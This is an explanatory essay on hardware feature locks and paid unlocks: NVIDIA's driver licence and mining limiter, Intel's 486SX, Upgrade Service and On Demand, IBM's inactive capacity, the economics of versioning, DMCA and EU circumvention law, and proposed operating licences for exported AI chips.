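NVIDIA has also restricted GeForce cards by contract. Around the start of 2018, it added a sentence to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers stating that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing such as cryptocurrency mining.

The rule applies to the driver because NVIDIA sells the card but only licenses the software. Without the driver, the owner can't use the card's full performance. NVIDIA's current licence keeps the ban and the exception. It also forbids customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting. If they break its terms, the licence ends automatically and they must destroy their copies.

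The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reports that a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gaming card cost $699, while NVIDIA's Tesla V100 for data centres cost over $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at calculations with very high numerical precision, so it was better value for customers who needed that precision. But a technician at a medical research institution told The Register that much of the institution's data didn't require it. He thought it reasonable for NVIDIA to void the warranty on a gaming card used in a server, but not to expose researchers to legal threats.

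NVIDIA said it had never designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, whereas its Tesla cards came with a suitable warranty and support. Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the change as a way to make customers buy the more expensive Tesla cards. Both explanations may be true.

NVIDIA was vague about what counted as a data centre. Its spokesperson described data centres as typically larger deployments, often in racks of several servers, that give many users constant access to GPUs. The company told The Register that it didn't intend to prohibit non-commercial research below that scale, and Fortune (2018) reported that NVIDIA considered most academic projects too small to count. When NVIDIA learned of a possible breach, it would discuss the matter with the customer case by case.

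The driver licence bans using the cards in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining, but nothing in the cards enforces the ban. In late 2021, a company that trained AI models in a data centre on RTX 3060s with the Ethereum mining limiter would have broken the licence, but the cards would have run at full speed. The limiter would have slowed Ethereum mining there, although the licence allowed it.

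### Why recognising a workload is harder

To check an activation licence, an Intel processor only has to run narrow tests, such as whether the signature is valid. Similarly, a film protected by DRM arrives encrypted, so the device doesn't have to recognise that it is playing a film or identify which one.

NVIDIA's limiter had to infer the owner's activity from how a program used the card. Although Ethereum's calculation is distinctive, the limiter made errors in both directions. It slowed Ethereum Classic, although NVIDIA's announcement named only Ethereum, while many other currencies ran at full speed. Some miners switched to those currencies, and others mined Ethereum and a second currency at the same time to use the capacity the limiter left idle.

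The data-centre ban would be even harder to build into a card, because it depends on how many servers there are, who uses them and for what purpose, and a card can't reliably observe any of these. NVIDIA's staff can settle an unclear case by talking to the customer, but firmware would need an exact threshold, and customers could arrange their equipment to stay below it.

A rule that restricted only the training of large AI models would face the same difficulty, because the chip would have to distinguish training from other work. AI developers can reorganise their calculations in many ways and still produce a useful model, whereas Ethereum miners had little freedom to change theirs because the network rejected any result that didn't follow its rules. Petrie's proposed operating licence avoids the problem by counting clock cycles, whatever the chip is computing.

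## The sellers' case: one design sold at several prices

Sellers have several reasons to disable working circuits that they have paid to make. The main one is that they can then sell one chip design at several prices, charging more to customers who need more from it.

### Commercial motives

The cost of designing a processor doesn't depend on how many the company sells. For a maker with both demanding and ordinary customers, it is often cheaper to design one chip and disable part of it for the ordinary customers than to design two. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives a simpler example, in which Sharp sold two DVD players that differed mainly in the remote control. On the cheaper model, a plastic cover hid the button for playing European discs, and enthusiasts restored the feature by cutting a hole in the cover.

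Locks also reduce the number of versions a seller has to stock. A distributor that wanted to offer every combination of five optional features would need 32 versions of each processor if the factory fixed the features permanently, but only one if activation codes could unlock them. In practice, Intel sold its features in bundles and didn't shrink its range to a single chip. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*, Anton Shilov expected that some Xeon models would lack certain features and that no licence could add them.

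A chip maker normally gets paid once per chip, then waits until the customer replaces it. Unlocks and metered features bring in money in between. A customer who outgrows a locked chip can pay to unlock more of it instead of fitting a new one, and the seller doesn't have to make another chip.

Once a lock exists, adding another model to the price list costs little and can change what people buy. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, cites an experiment in which 43 per cent of people chose a $179.99 Panasonic microwave oven over a $109.99 Emerson. When the researchers added a $199.99 Panasonic, 60 per cent chose the $179.99 model, perhaps because it now looked like the compromise. Intel listed its Virtual RAID feature in three versions, although that doesn't prove it had this effect in mind.

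### Faulty chips and the 486SX

Disabling circuits also lets a maker sell partly defective chips, such as those with one bad core. Buyers sometimes assume that a maker disabled circuits for this reason when it may not have.

Intel's 486 processor, which began shipping in volume in 1989, included a floating-point unit, circuitry that speeds up arithmetic with decimals. According to the hobbyist history *486SX vs 486DX*, Intel released a cheaper 486SX without a usable floating-point unit in April 1991 and renamed the original the 486DX. The history attributes the release to Intel's need to compete with AMD's new copy of the older 386.

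A rumour spread that Intel made the SX to use up chips with faulty floating-point units. OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, a post on a PC history blog, gives reasons to doubt it. Faults should have been most common when the 486 was new, yet Intel sold no SX for about the first 18 months. The SX and DX also reported different identity codes, and the blogger found no evidence that Intel could change the code after manufacture.

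A man who says he was Intel's product engineer for the first two versions of the SX commented on the post. He wrote that Intel disabled the unit with a wire inside the chip's package and never tested whether it worked. By his account, few chips were faulty, a fault would rarely have damaged that unit alone, and Intel wanted to sell to the cheaper end of the market without cutting the price of its flagship. His account fits the dates and the identity codes, but it is unconfirmed because Intel never gave its own. Another commenter pointed to Intel presentations from 1990 that, in his reading, suggested the company would sell partly defective chips, and Intel may have done both.

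The prices make the engineer's explanation more plausible. Tredennick (1991), in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, listed three products that Intel was making from essentially the same silicon. The 486DX cost $588 and the 486SX cost $258. The 487SX, a fully working chip that Intel sold as an upgrade for SX owners, cost $799. Tredennick asked whether Intel had finally gone too far. An online copy of his article adds that the 486SX was a big success.

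From about late 1992, Intel made a smaller 486SX with no floating-point unit at all. By then it was presumably selling enough 486SXs for the savings on silicon to outweigh the cost of a separate design.

### Damaged goods

IBM went further than Intel with a cheaper laser printer in 1990. The LaserPrinter E printed five pages a minute and the standard model ten, but the two were otherwise identical. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine discovered that IBM had added chips to the cheaper printer to slow it down.

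The printer became a standard example in economics after Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, used it to explain why a manufacturer might deliberately spoil part of its output. The slow printer reached customers who wouldn't pay for the fast one, and its slowness discouraged the fast printer's buyers from switching. Deneckere and McAfee showed that the seller and every type of buyer can end up better off.

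The practice is older than electronics. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs would have cost little, but the companies left them off "to frighten the rich" into buying second-class tickets.

### A worked example

Suppose a chip costs $400 to make, whether or not the maker disables part of it. Ordinary buyers value the basic version at $1,000 and the full version at $1,100. Heavy users need the locked feature, so they value the basic version at $1,200 and the full version at $2,200. The seller can't tell the two kinds of customer apart.

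Suppose a market has 70 ordinary buyers and 30 heavy users. If the seller offers only the full version, its best price is $1,100. Everyone buys at that price, and the seller earns $700 on each of 100 chips, or $70,000. At $2,200, it would sell only to the heavy users and earn $54,000.

If the seller offers both versions, it can charge ordinary buyers $1,000 for the basic one. It can't charge heavy users $2,200 for the full one, because they would be $200 better off buying the basic version. It has to lower the full version's price to $2,000, which gives them the same $200 benefit. *Versioning* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) applies the same reasoning to a publisher that sells information immediately at one price and later at a lower one. The publisher has to discount the immediate version until impatient readers prefer it.

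At prices of $1,000 and $2,000, the seller earns $90,000. Each heavy user pays $900 more than before, and each ordinary buyer gets a chip worth $100 less to them. Economists measure the overall effect by total welfare, which here means the chips' value to their buyers minus the cost of making them. It falls by $7,000 because 70 ordinary buyers lose a feature that would have cost nothing to leave on.

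If there are instead 40 ordinary buyers and 60 heavy users, a seller with one version does best by charging $2,200, which is more than the ordinary buyers will pay. If it offers two versions, the ordinary buyers get a chip and the heavy users pay $200 less.

| Market | What the seller offers | Chips sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary, 30 heavy | Full version at $1,100 | 100 | $70,000 | $33,000 | $103,000 |
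| 70 ordinary, 30 heavy | Basic at $1,000, full at $2,000 | 100 | $90,000 | $6,000 | $96,000 |
| 40 ordinary, 60 heavy | Full version at $2,200 | 60 | $108,000 | $0 | $108,000 |
| 40 ordinary, 60 heavy | Basic at $1,000, full at $2,000 | 100 | $120,000 | $12,000 | $132,000 |

The lock helps ordinary buyers get a chip only if the seller would otherwise have priced them out. If the seller would have served them anyway, the lock only makes their chips worse. With these valuations, a seller with one version would price ordinary buyers out once heavy users made up more than about 39 per cent of the market. Two versions are more profitable than one when heavy users make up between 10 and 75 per cent, so the seller would use the lock in some markets where it harms ordinary buyers and in others where it helps them.

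Varian proposes the same test for competition policy, asking whether the cheaper version reaches buyers whom the seller would otherwise have ignored. Outsiders find this hard to judge, because it depends on the single price the seller would have charged instead. Varian also notes that the conditions for everyone to gain are much stricter when a market has more than two kinds of buyer, as real markets do.

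Design costs can reverse the conclusion about the first market. Suppose that the design cost $80,000. A single version would earn $70,000, so the company wouldn't develop the chip. Two versions would earn $90,000, so the choice is between a chip with a lock and no chip. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, regard this as the clearest case for selling several versions. They also tell sellers that a company can always claim to be recovering an investment, and add that "this may even be true". Buyers can rarely check, because they don't know what the chip cost to design.

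The seller must also have some control over its price. McAfee points out that when disabling a feature saves no money, a competitive market would offer only the full version. If a rival sold an equally good chip with everything enabled for $1,200, the heavy users would leave, and the seller would have to cut its price or remove the lock.

### Which features are worth locking

A lock can lose the seller money if it spoils the chip for everyone equally. McAfee worked out exactly when a cut-down version pays. If *v* is a buyer's value for the full product, *λ(v)* the same buyer's value for the cut-down one and *c* the cost of making either, the fraction

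(*λ(v)* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

must fall as *v* rises. In other words, the cut-down version has to keep most of its value for ordinary buyers and lose much more of it for heavy users. In the example, the fraction is 600/700, or 86 per cent, for ordinary buyers and 800/1,800, or 44 per cent, for heavy users.

If the seller instead slowed the whole chip, so that everyone valued the basic version at 80 per cent of the full one, ordinary buyers would pay $880 for it. Heavy users would value it at $1,760, so the seller would have to cut the price of the full version to $1,320 to stop them from choosing the basic one. In the market with 70 ordinary buyers, the seller would earn $61,200, less than it would from a single version.

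Sellers should therefore lock features that a minority needs badly and most customers hardly miss. Intel's choice of accelerators fits this rule, since Tom's Hardware noted that not all Xeon users would need all of them. The seller's ideal basic version does an ordinary buyer's work but is worth no more to a heavy user than to an ordinary one. If heavy users in the example valued the basic version at $1,000 instead of $1,200, the seller could charge them the full $2,200. In the first market it would then earn $96,000, and the buyers would gain nothing.

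### What a later unlock changes

The 486SX's limits were permanent, so its owner could get a floating-point unit only by buying a second chip, which left the first idle. The two chips together cost $1,057, while buying a 486DX at the start would have cost $588. An Intel On Demand customer could instead activate a feature in the chip already in the server.

Unlocks sold after purchase help buyers whose needs change. Suppose 10 of the 70 ordinary buyers in the example become heavy users a year later. With a factory-fixed chip, they would have to pay $2,000 for a new one to get a feature worth only $1,000 to them. Most would do without. If the seller offers an unlock for just under $1,000, they will buy it, and the seller earns almost $10,000 without making another chip. Neither the seller nor the customer then has to predict demand so precisely.

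But the seller can't cut the price of the unlock to $100, the most that ordinary buyers would pay. Heavy users would then buy the basic chip and unlock it for a total of $1,100, leaving the seller with the same $70,000 it earned from one version. The feature therefore stays off in the other 60 chips, although turning it on would cost almost nothing. Unlike owners of a chip whose features were fixed at the factory, the owners of these chips could still add the feature after the sale, and they can see that only the price prevents it.

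Selling an unlock later also conflicts with using defective chips. The seller can't charge for a feature that turns out to be broken, so it has to test the locked circuits and find another use for chips that fail. According to the engineer who commented on the 486SX, Intel didn't test the part it had disabled.

Revenue from upgrades may also give a seller a reason to make the basic version worse. In *Experience Information Goods*, a theoretical study of products such as software, a monopolist that earns more from upgrades reduces the quality of its basic version to the lowest level that still shows buyers what the full version is like. A server processor has to do useful work from its first day, so a chip maker has less room to cut quality than a software company offering a trial version.

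### IBM's record with inactive capacity

IBM provides the longest test of whether customers will buy hardware that is partly switched off. It introduced permanent activation on its iSeries business servers in autumn 2002, according to its *iSeries CUoD Planning Guide* (2003). The machines it introduced in 2025 still contain inactive capacity.

By 2003, the smallest server in the scheme came with three active processors and three on standby, and the largest with 24 active and eight on standby. Customers paid the current list price for an activation, whether they bought it with the server or years later. Renting a processor for about 45 days cost as much as buying it, so for a retailer that needed an extra processor for three weeks each December, renting would cost less than buying over two years but more over three.

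Some of the terms favoured IBM. A customer had to activate every standby processor before ordering an upgrade to a newer model, and IBM set its upgrade prices on that basis. Software makers that charged by the processor also wanted more money when a customer activated another one.

The scheme had become routine a decade later. Hertvik (2012), in *Admin Alert*, a column for people who run IBM systems, wrote that customers usually bought more capacity than they needed. Activating another processor could cost more than $40,000, including the extra operating system licence, so he advised readers to use IBM's free 30-day trial first. He said openly that IBM offered the trial to make money from the unused processors, but he didn't object and called the scheme beautifully designed.

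IBM has been selling inactive capacity for more than twenty years, which suggests that its customers accept the practice but doesn't prove that they like it. Many of them depend on applications written for IBM i, an operating system that runs only on IBM's machines, so they can't easily switch to another supplier. Extra processor cores are also unusually easy to value because they do more of the work that the server already does, whereas an Intel accelerator helps only if the customer's software can use it.

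The buyers who accept these terms are companies that have growing or seasonal workloads and staff who can compare the price of an activation with the price of another server. An interruption may cost them more than the idle hardware. When they sign the contract, they also know what is inactive.

People who buy for themselves react differently. *Consumer Response to Versioning* (Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan, 2011) reports six studies of products that a company had made by removing or degrading features of a better model. Participants thought this unfair and were less willing to buy from the brand. They expected a better product to cost more to make, and objected when the company had gone to extra trouble to make a worse one. They minded less when they believed the practice was common, or when the two versions seemed less alike.

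IBM may therefore have succeeded partly because its customers have had many years to get used to the scheme. Selling to businesses was not enough on its own, since Intel also aimed On Demand at companies that run servers and seems to have dropped the programme within a few years.

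## The owners' case: paying again for hardware already bought

Many owners see a locked chip as a complete product that the seller still partly controls after the sale, while sellers see it as a cheaper product. These owners object to paying for the unlock and to needing the seller's cooperation for as long as they keep the machine. Intel tried selling unlocks to home users in 2010 and to companies in 2022, and seems to have given up both times.

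### What a sale transfers

In the owners' view, a person who buys a machine buys all of it and may use any part they can get to work. According to TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades*, hardware buyers generally expect to get every physical capability at purchase and treat software licences separately. Telepolis' *Nie będziesz miał procesora i będziesz szczęśliwy. Intel wycofuje się po cichu*, a Polish report on Intel On Demand, mentions critics who compared the scheme to computer games whose makers charge for extras the games already contain.

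Sellers reply that the price covers only the working part. The first processor in Intel's 2010 scheme was the Pentium G6951. Its silicon had 4 MB of cache (fast memory on the chip), but Intel disabled 1 MB of it in its Pentiums. Intel was already selling the G6950, which ran at the same speed with the same cache disabled but couldn't be unlocked. *Intel's upgradable processor* (syaifulblaze, 2011), a blog repost of an Ars Technica article, gave an expected price of about $90 in bulk for both chips. If so, buyers of the G6951 paid nothing extra for the disabled cache. One commenter on Slashdot (2011) argued that Intel was only adding options, which couldn't leave anyone worse off.

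That is a good answer to the complaint about paying twice, but it doesn't settle who should control the circuits. Owners of Sharp's cheaper DVD player could reach the hidden button without Sharp's permission by cutting a hole in the cover. A lock that accepts only the seller's digital signature removes that option. The commenter's argument also assumes that the seller would charge the same for the basic chip if it couldn't lock anything. In the earlier example with 70 ordinary buyers, a seller without a lock would have sold them the full version for $1,100, so the lock left them worse off.

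Owners can also object to the locked circuits themselves, which make the chip larger and more expensive to make and can leak a little current when idle. This is probably the weakest of the objections, because designers can often cut the power to an unused block, and an enabled accelerator that the customer ignored would take up the same space. A smaller chip made specially for basic buyers might even cost them more, because they would have to cover its design. The objection is stronger when the basic chip sells in large enough numbers to justify its own design, as the 486SX eventually did.

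### Needing the seller later

Lenovo's *Overview of Intel® On Demand activation processes* describes the upgrades as part numbers that customers order like any other option. But unlike a memory module, which a customer can install without contacting its maker again, an On Demand upgrade bought separately does nothing until the seller's website issues a key for a specific processor.

To move paid features to a replacement processor, the owner needs the failed one's identity number and should read it before removing the processor, according to Lenovo's *Retrieving and activating Intel® On Demand*. An owner who never recorded the number may struggle to get it if the failed processor won't start. Installation can also go wrong. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists nine error messages and advises contacting Lenovo for five of them, in one case only if the problem persists.

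The seller can fairly answer that its involvement also helps the customer when hardware fails. If a separate accelerator card burns out after its warranty ends, the customer has to buy another, but Lenovo's customer can move the features to a replacement processor.

Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against digital locks, raised a broader objection in 2010. In eWeek's *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*, he argued that the business model gives companies full property rights and leaves everyone else "mere tenants". He added that Intel's processors had become valuable because other people were free to build software, peripherals and networks around them, and asked whether Intel would sue someone who worked out how to unlock a chip without paying. Intel's spokesman, George Alfs, told the BBC that the scheme offered flexibility and saved people from buying a new computer or taking theirs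 in for an upgrade. Those upgrades would be just as convenient if the seller had no continuing control over the chip.

The term "tenant" fits owners better under some schemes than others. An owner with a one-time On Demand licence needs the seller at activation and again if the processor fails. NVIDIA's vGPU customers are much more like tenants, because their virtual machines have to keep renewing their licences.

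### The Intel Upgrade Service, 2010 to 2011

The scheme that provoked Doctorow became widely known when a reader of the technology site Engadget found a $50 upgrade card at Best Buy, an American electronics chain. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Charging $50 to Unlock CPU's Full Features* identifies it as an upgrade for one Gateway desktop model containing the G6951. The card turned on 1 MB of disabled cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two sequences of instructions at once. The trial covered only parts of Canada, the Netherlands, Spain and the US, according to Ubergizmo's *Intel Processor Performance Upgrade Card Boosts Your Chip For $50* (2010).

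The owner downloaded a program from Intel and typed in the code from the card. Intel's activation server then checked the code. After the upgrade, the processor counted as a different model, the G6952.

The upgrade was poor value for anyone who knew from the start that they wanted the faster chip. The G6951 cost $99, so the chip and the upgrade card together cost $149. WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* cites a review which found that a Core i3 cost only about $15 more than the Pentium. Buying the Pentium and the card therefore cost about $35 more than buying the Core i3, and the upgraded Pentium was still slightly slower.

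TechPowerUp also saw little value in buying the chip and card together, but suggested that companies could later upgrade many computers without opening them. WikiChip makes a similar case for laptops and tablets, whose owners often can't replace the processor. It attributes the controversy mainly to misunderstanding, and notes that no other Pentium of that generation had Hyper-Threading either.

Much of the press was hostile. The Ars Technica article described reactions ranging from surprise to "outright disgust". CIO's *Intel must prove CPU upgrade is worth the cost* warned that Intel might alienate the power users it hoped to attract, because they might resent paying to fix an "intentionally crippled CPU".

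Intel extended the scheme anyway. Vättö (2011), in *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models*, lists three more processors, which gained speed rather than Hyper-Threading:

| Processor as sold | After the upgrade | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium G6951 (2010) | Pentium G6952 | Hyper-Threading; cache from 3 to 4 MB |
| Core i3-2312M, for laptops (2011) | Core i3-2393M | 2.1 to 2.5 GHz; cache from 3 to 4 MB |
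| Core i3-2102 (2011) | Core i3-2153 | 3.1 to 3.6 GHz |
| Pentium G622 (2011) | Pentium G693 | 2.6 to 3.2 GHz |

This time Intel aimed at small and medium-sized businesses and let its dealers set the price, according to CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program*. An Intel spokesperson told CRN that the reception of the 2010 trial was "generally positive" and that running the scheme cost almost nothing because Intel's product range was already so complex, though Intel had an interest in saying so. The two computer builders CRN interviewed disagreed with each other about the scheme. Tim Ulmen of Midwest IT Solutions Group liked the idea of selling a cheaper PC and upgrading it as the customer's needs grew, which would also bring in revenue for firms like his. Todd Swank of Nor-Tech thought Intel was wasting its resources and couldn't imagine presenting the feature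 to a customer as a benefit.

Intel later dropped the service, in 2011 by some accounts and in 2013 according to WikiChip. TechRadar reports that Intel quickly discontinued it after the bad reviews, but also describes it as limited to a single model, which omits the 2011 extension. An unused upgrade card presumably became worthless when Intel turned off the activation server.

### How Intel On Demand ended

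Intel introduced its plan for Xeon processors in 2021 and launched On Demand commercially in November 2022. At launch, TweakTown accepted that a data centre might benefit from adding features without replacing a processor, but wrote that the scheme "starts a dark path".

Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. The repository is now read-only, although others can still copy and develop the code. Intel also removed most of its web pages about the programme but left some old PDF documents online. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't offer On Demand, according to Killian in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. The press noticed only in February 2026, after the Linux news site Phoronix reported the archived repository.

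Intel does not appear to have announced or explained the end of the programme. The closest thing to a statement is TechSpot's report that the company has no plans to support the software project. Telepolis noted that Intel had not taken an official position and had said nothing about On Demand for more than a year.

The reasons in the press are therefore inferences:

- **Large cloud companies refused to pay.** TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* argues that extra fees made little sense for companies that buy processors in huge numbers, and that this contributed to Intel's decision. TechRadar makes the same claim and adds that smaller companies worried about long-term costs and complexity. Neither names a customer.
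- **Buyers resented the principle.** Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports widespread criticism of charging for circuits already in the processor. But it also calls it unclear whether On Demand ever took off, so it can't show that the criticism cost Intel sales.
- **AMD had better processors.** A commenter on Slashdot's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing* wrote in 2022 that AMD's rival chips were so much better that a buyer would have to really want Intel's accelerators. That is one reader's opinion, but it would explain weak sales even if nobody objected to the locks.
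- **Intel had other priorities.** TechSpot suggests that the company is now more interested in making money from AI accelerators.

The way Intel sold the features may also have given few companies a reason to use On Demand. Killian notes that companies could instead pay more at the outset for a fully enabled processor. That option suited those that already knew they needed an accelerator, which left mainly the companies that discovered the need later. Intel had also argued that On Demand let businesses move costs from capital spending to running costs, but this was true only of the metered version, because a one-time licence was another purchase.

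### How far two failures generalise

Both failures involve the same company, and both times buyers had a good alternative. In 2010 a Core i3 cost less than an unlocked Pentium, and in 2022 buyers could choose AMD or a fully enabled Xeon. The first scheme was also a small trial on a cheap processor that would rarely appeal to the enthusiasts who reviewed it.

Intel published no sales figures for either scheme, and it is hard to tell whether companies that left a feature such as the data-streaming accelerator off resented paying to unlock it or had no use for it. Most of the recorded anger came from journalists and readers of technology sites, who may not buy servers.

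IBM has sold inactive capacity for more than twenty years, and NVIDIA still licenses vGPU software. When a Tom's Hardware reader commented in 2026 that even NVIDIA's chief executive wasn't charging for on-demand features, another pointed to the company's licence servers. People may mind less when the charge appears to be for software, although some vGPU licences limit what a physical GPU can do.

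The Intel cases are good evidence that customers won't pay much to unlock a feature few of them need, particularly when they can buy something comparable elsewhere. They give little support to the claim that buyers reject every paid unlock.

### What happens to the locked features

Customers with an activated one-time licence should lose the feature only if the processor fails and the seller no longer issues keys for replacements. Metered customers have less protection because they never bought a permanent right to the feature, so their continued access depends on their contract with the server provider.

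A customer holding an unused code is worse off, because the code is only a voucher for a key. If the website closes, the customer will have paid for a feature that can't be turned on. Owners who never ordered the features may lose the chance to buy them, leaving working accelerators in their processors that nobody can legitimately enable.

It is unclear when the keys will become unavailable. Lenovo still published activation instructions in August 2026, nine months after Intel archived its code, but they may have been out of date and don't prove that customers could still order an upgrade. Anyone with unused upgrade codes has good reason to redeem them soon.

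### Whether the law protects the lock

Killian hoped that someone would find a way to unlock the processors once Intel stopped selling keys. In the United States, whether this would be legal depends largely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally prohibits bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024).

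The law clearly covers the encryption on a film. Mondaq's *Librarian of Congress Adopts New Exemptions Under Section 1201 of the DMCA* notes that software is also a copyrighted work. But an accelerator is a circuit, and compressing data with it doesn't copy anyone's work. A separate US law protects chip layouts, but it restricts copying the layout, and a Xeon's owner only wants to use the chip.

Intel could argue that the lock also protects the firmware. American courts have disagreed about similar arguments. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), a printer maker sued a company whose chips allowed cheaper toner cartridges to work in its printers. The appeals court rejected the section 1201 claim, partly because anyone who owned the printer could already read the program the lock supposedly protected. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), a dispute over garage-door remotes, another court required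 a connection between bypassing the lock and infringing copyright. A third court, in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), did not require one. Someone who merely switched on an accelerator would have a good defence under the first two decisions and a less certain one under the third.

The owner's position is weaker with NVIDIA's vGPU licences, because the licence check runs in NVIDIA's copyrighted driver. Anyone who altered the driver to skip the check would probably infringe the copyright or break the licence, even if section 1201 did not apply.

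Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing digital locks, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The current exemptions run from October 2024 to October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a type of copyrighted work in the next three years. Exemptions don't renew automatically. In 2024, nobody petitioned to keep one that helped disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, so the Register recommended renewing only the others.

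Two of the best-known exemptions don't help the owner of a locked Xeon. The phone-unlocking exemption lets people change mobile networks, not turn on a processor's features. The repair exemption has covered consumer devices in general since 2021, according to techyes' *Us copyright office dmca section 1201 exemption rulemaking report* (2021), but a data-centre server is hardly one. The rule also defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications or to authorised changes, which doesn't include turning on an accelerator that was off when the customer bought the processor. Separate bans on supplying tools for bypassing locks also remain, so even an owner with an exemption might have to make the tool.

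In TechNation, Nathan Proctor of the consumer group US PIRG argues that manufacturers of products from tablets to tractors use a quirk of copyright law to stop people from repairing what they own. He was pleased that people could still legally bypass locks to fix medical equipment. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has noted that section 1201 affects more activities as more devices contain software. It agreed with the Librarian of Congress that some of the problems might need a broader solution than exemptions.

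EU law also focuses on copyright. Directive 2001/29/EC requires member states to prohibit people from bypassing measures that protect copyrighted works such as films. Directive 2009/24/EC sets a narrower rule for software, aimed at people who sell tools intended only to remove a program's protection, or who keep them for commercial purposes. Neither directive mentions locks on circuits.

The EU's highest court considered a somewhat similar case in Sony v. Datel (2024). Datel sold software that let players remove limits in a PlayStation Portable racing game, for example by using drivers they hadn't yet unlocked. The software changed temporary values in the console's memory but not the game's code, and the court held that the directive on software copyright did not protect those values. Changing a stored setting to turn on an accelerator looks more like what Datel's software did than like copying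 a film. An owner who could remove a lock only by replacing the maker's firmware would have a weaker case, because that firmware is a copyrighted program.

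## The case for reuse: operating licences for AI chips

Some owners object to paid unlocks because the seller keeps some control of a machine after selling it. For AI chips, some researchers want governments to have even greater control after sale, through operating licences that a regulator would have to keep renewing. Export law already affects what some AI chips can do, but so far only through limits that the maker sets before sale.

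### Chips limited for export

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, began limiting exports of AI chips to China. The limits took account of how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sharing their results.

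NVIDIA responded with export versions of its AI chips. The A800 was an A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 was an H100 with links at 400 instead of 900. Both did most AI calculations as fast as the originals. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based the limits on calculating speed instead of link speed, so the A800 and H800 needed export licences too. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory.

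NVIDIA set these limits before sale and applied them to every buyer, so a Chinese hospital received the same slow links as a military laboratory. Later rule changes also had no effect on chips already delivered. An H800 that reached Shanghai in mid-2023 kept working after BIS restricted the model that October. With operating licences, a government could treat the hospital and the laboratory differently, and could revise those decisions after delivery.

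The US government has since relied less on slower chips. In August 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China (RAND, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, 2025). In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case reviews of applications to export faster chips to China, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X (BIS 2026). The rule caps shipments of each chip at half the number that customers have already bought for use in the United States (CNAS 2026). NVIDIA also sells the H200 to American customers, so the government was now limiting how many chips could be sold and to whom, instead of asking for a special model.

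Another part of American export law treats a locked feature as missing. Category 5A002.a covers products with certain kinds of encryption. If the customer needs a licence key to use the encryption, BIS doesn't control the product under that category until someone activates the encryption. The key can depend on a serial number or be a digitally signed certificate, much like Intel's licence files. Advocates of operating licences can cite this as a case where regulators already rely on a cryptographic lock, but the precedent is limited because the key is an activation licence that nobody has to renew.

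### Why advocates single out AI chips

Licensing AI chips would affect far fewer devices than licensing every computer, which would have few supporters. High-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The developers of the most capable models may each use more than 100,000 of them and spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so a regulator could concentrate on a few large companies and leave universities and start-ups alone.

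Few companies can make cutting-edge AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate to put a governance mechanism in every such chip. Training data and algorithms would be harder for these countries to control, because people can easily copy them.

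Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the plan depends on chip production remaining concentrated, which may last only about as long as it would take to develop the locks and put them into enough chips. Every year also adds chips without locks to the world's stock, which O'Gara and colleagues give as a reason to prefer methods that could work on chips already in use.

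Smuggling, as in the reported Malaysian case, is the most immediate reason for the proposal. CNAS (2023) expected the problem to grow even if the rules stayed the same. A fixed performance limit covers more chip models as the technology improves, so more chips are controlled and there are more opportunities to divert them. Export officials can't follow each chip, but with operating licences they wouldn't have to, because a stolen or smuggled chip's licence would expire and its holder would have to apply for another.

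Advocates also present the licences as a way to sell more chips. Under broad export bans, American companies lose customers and other countries have a reason to build supply chains without American parts. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise that new restrictions would not apply to exported chips that had them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* sets out a similar bargain, with offline licensing among the qualifying features. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research into the idea, think governments would need extremely high confidence in the locks before rolling back existing controls, and that a more realistic result would be fewer new controls on countries that are neither allies nor adversaries.

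Chip makers might also want these controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a company could use them to keep products in their intended markets, and give the example of customers who train AI on large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming cards in breach of its terms. A chip that could report or limit its own use would give NVIDIA a technical means of enforcing its ban on using those cards in data centres. Supporters count this as an incentive for makers to cooperate, though owners who already resent artificial limits would probably see it as a reason to oppose the scheme.

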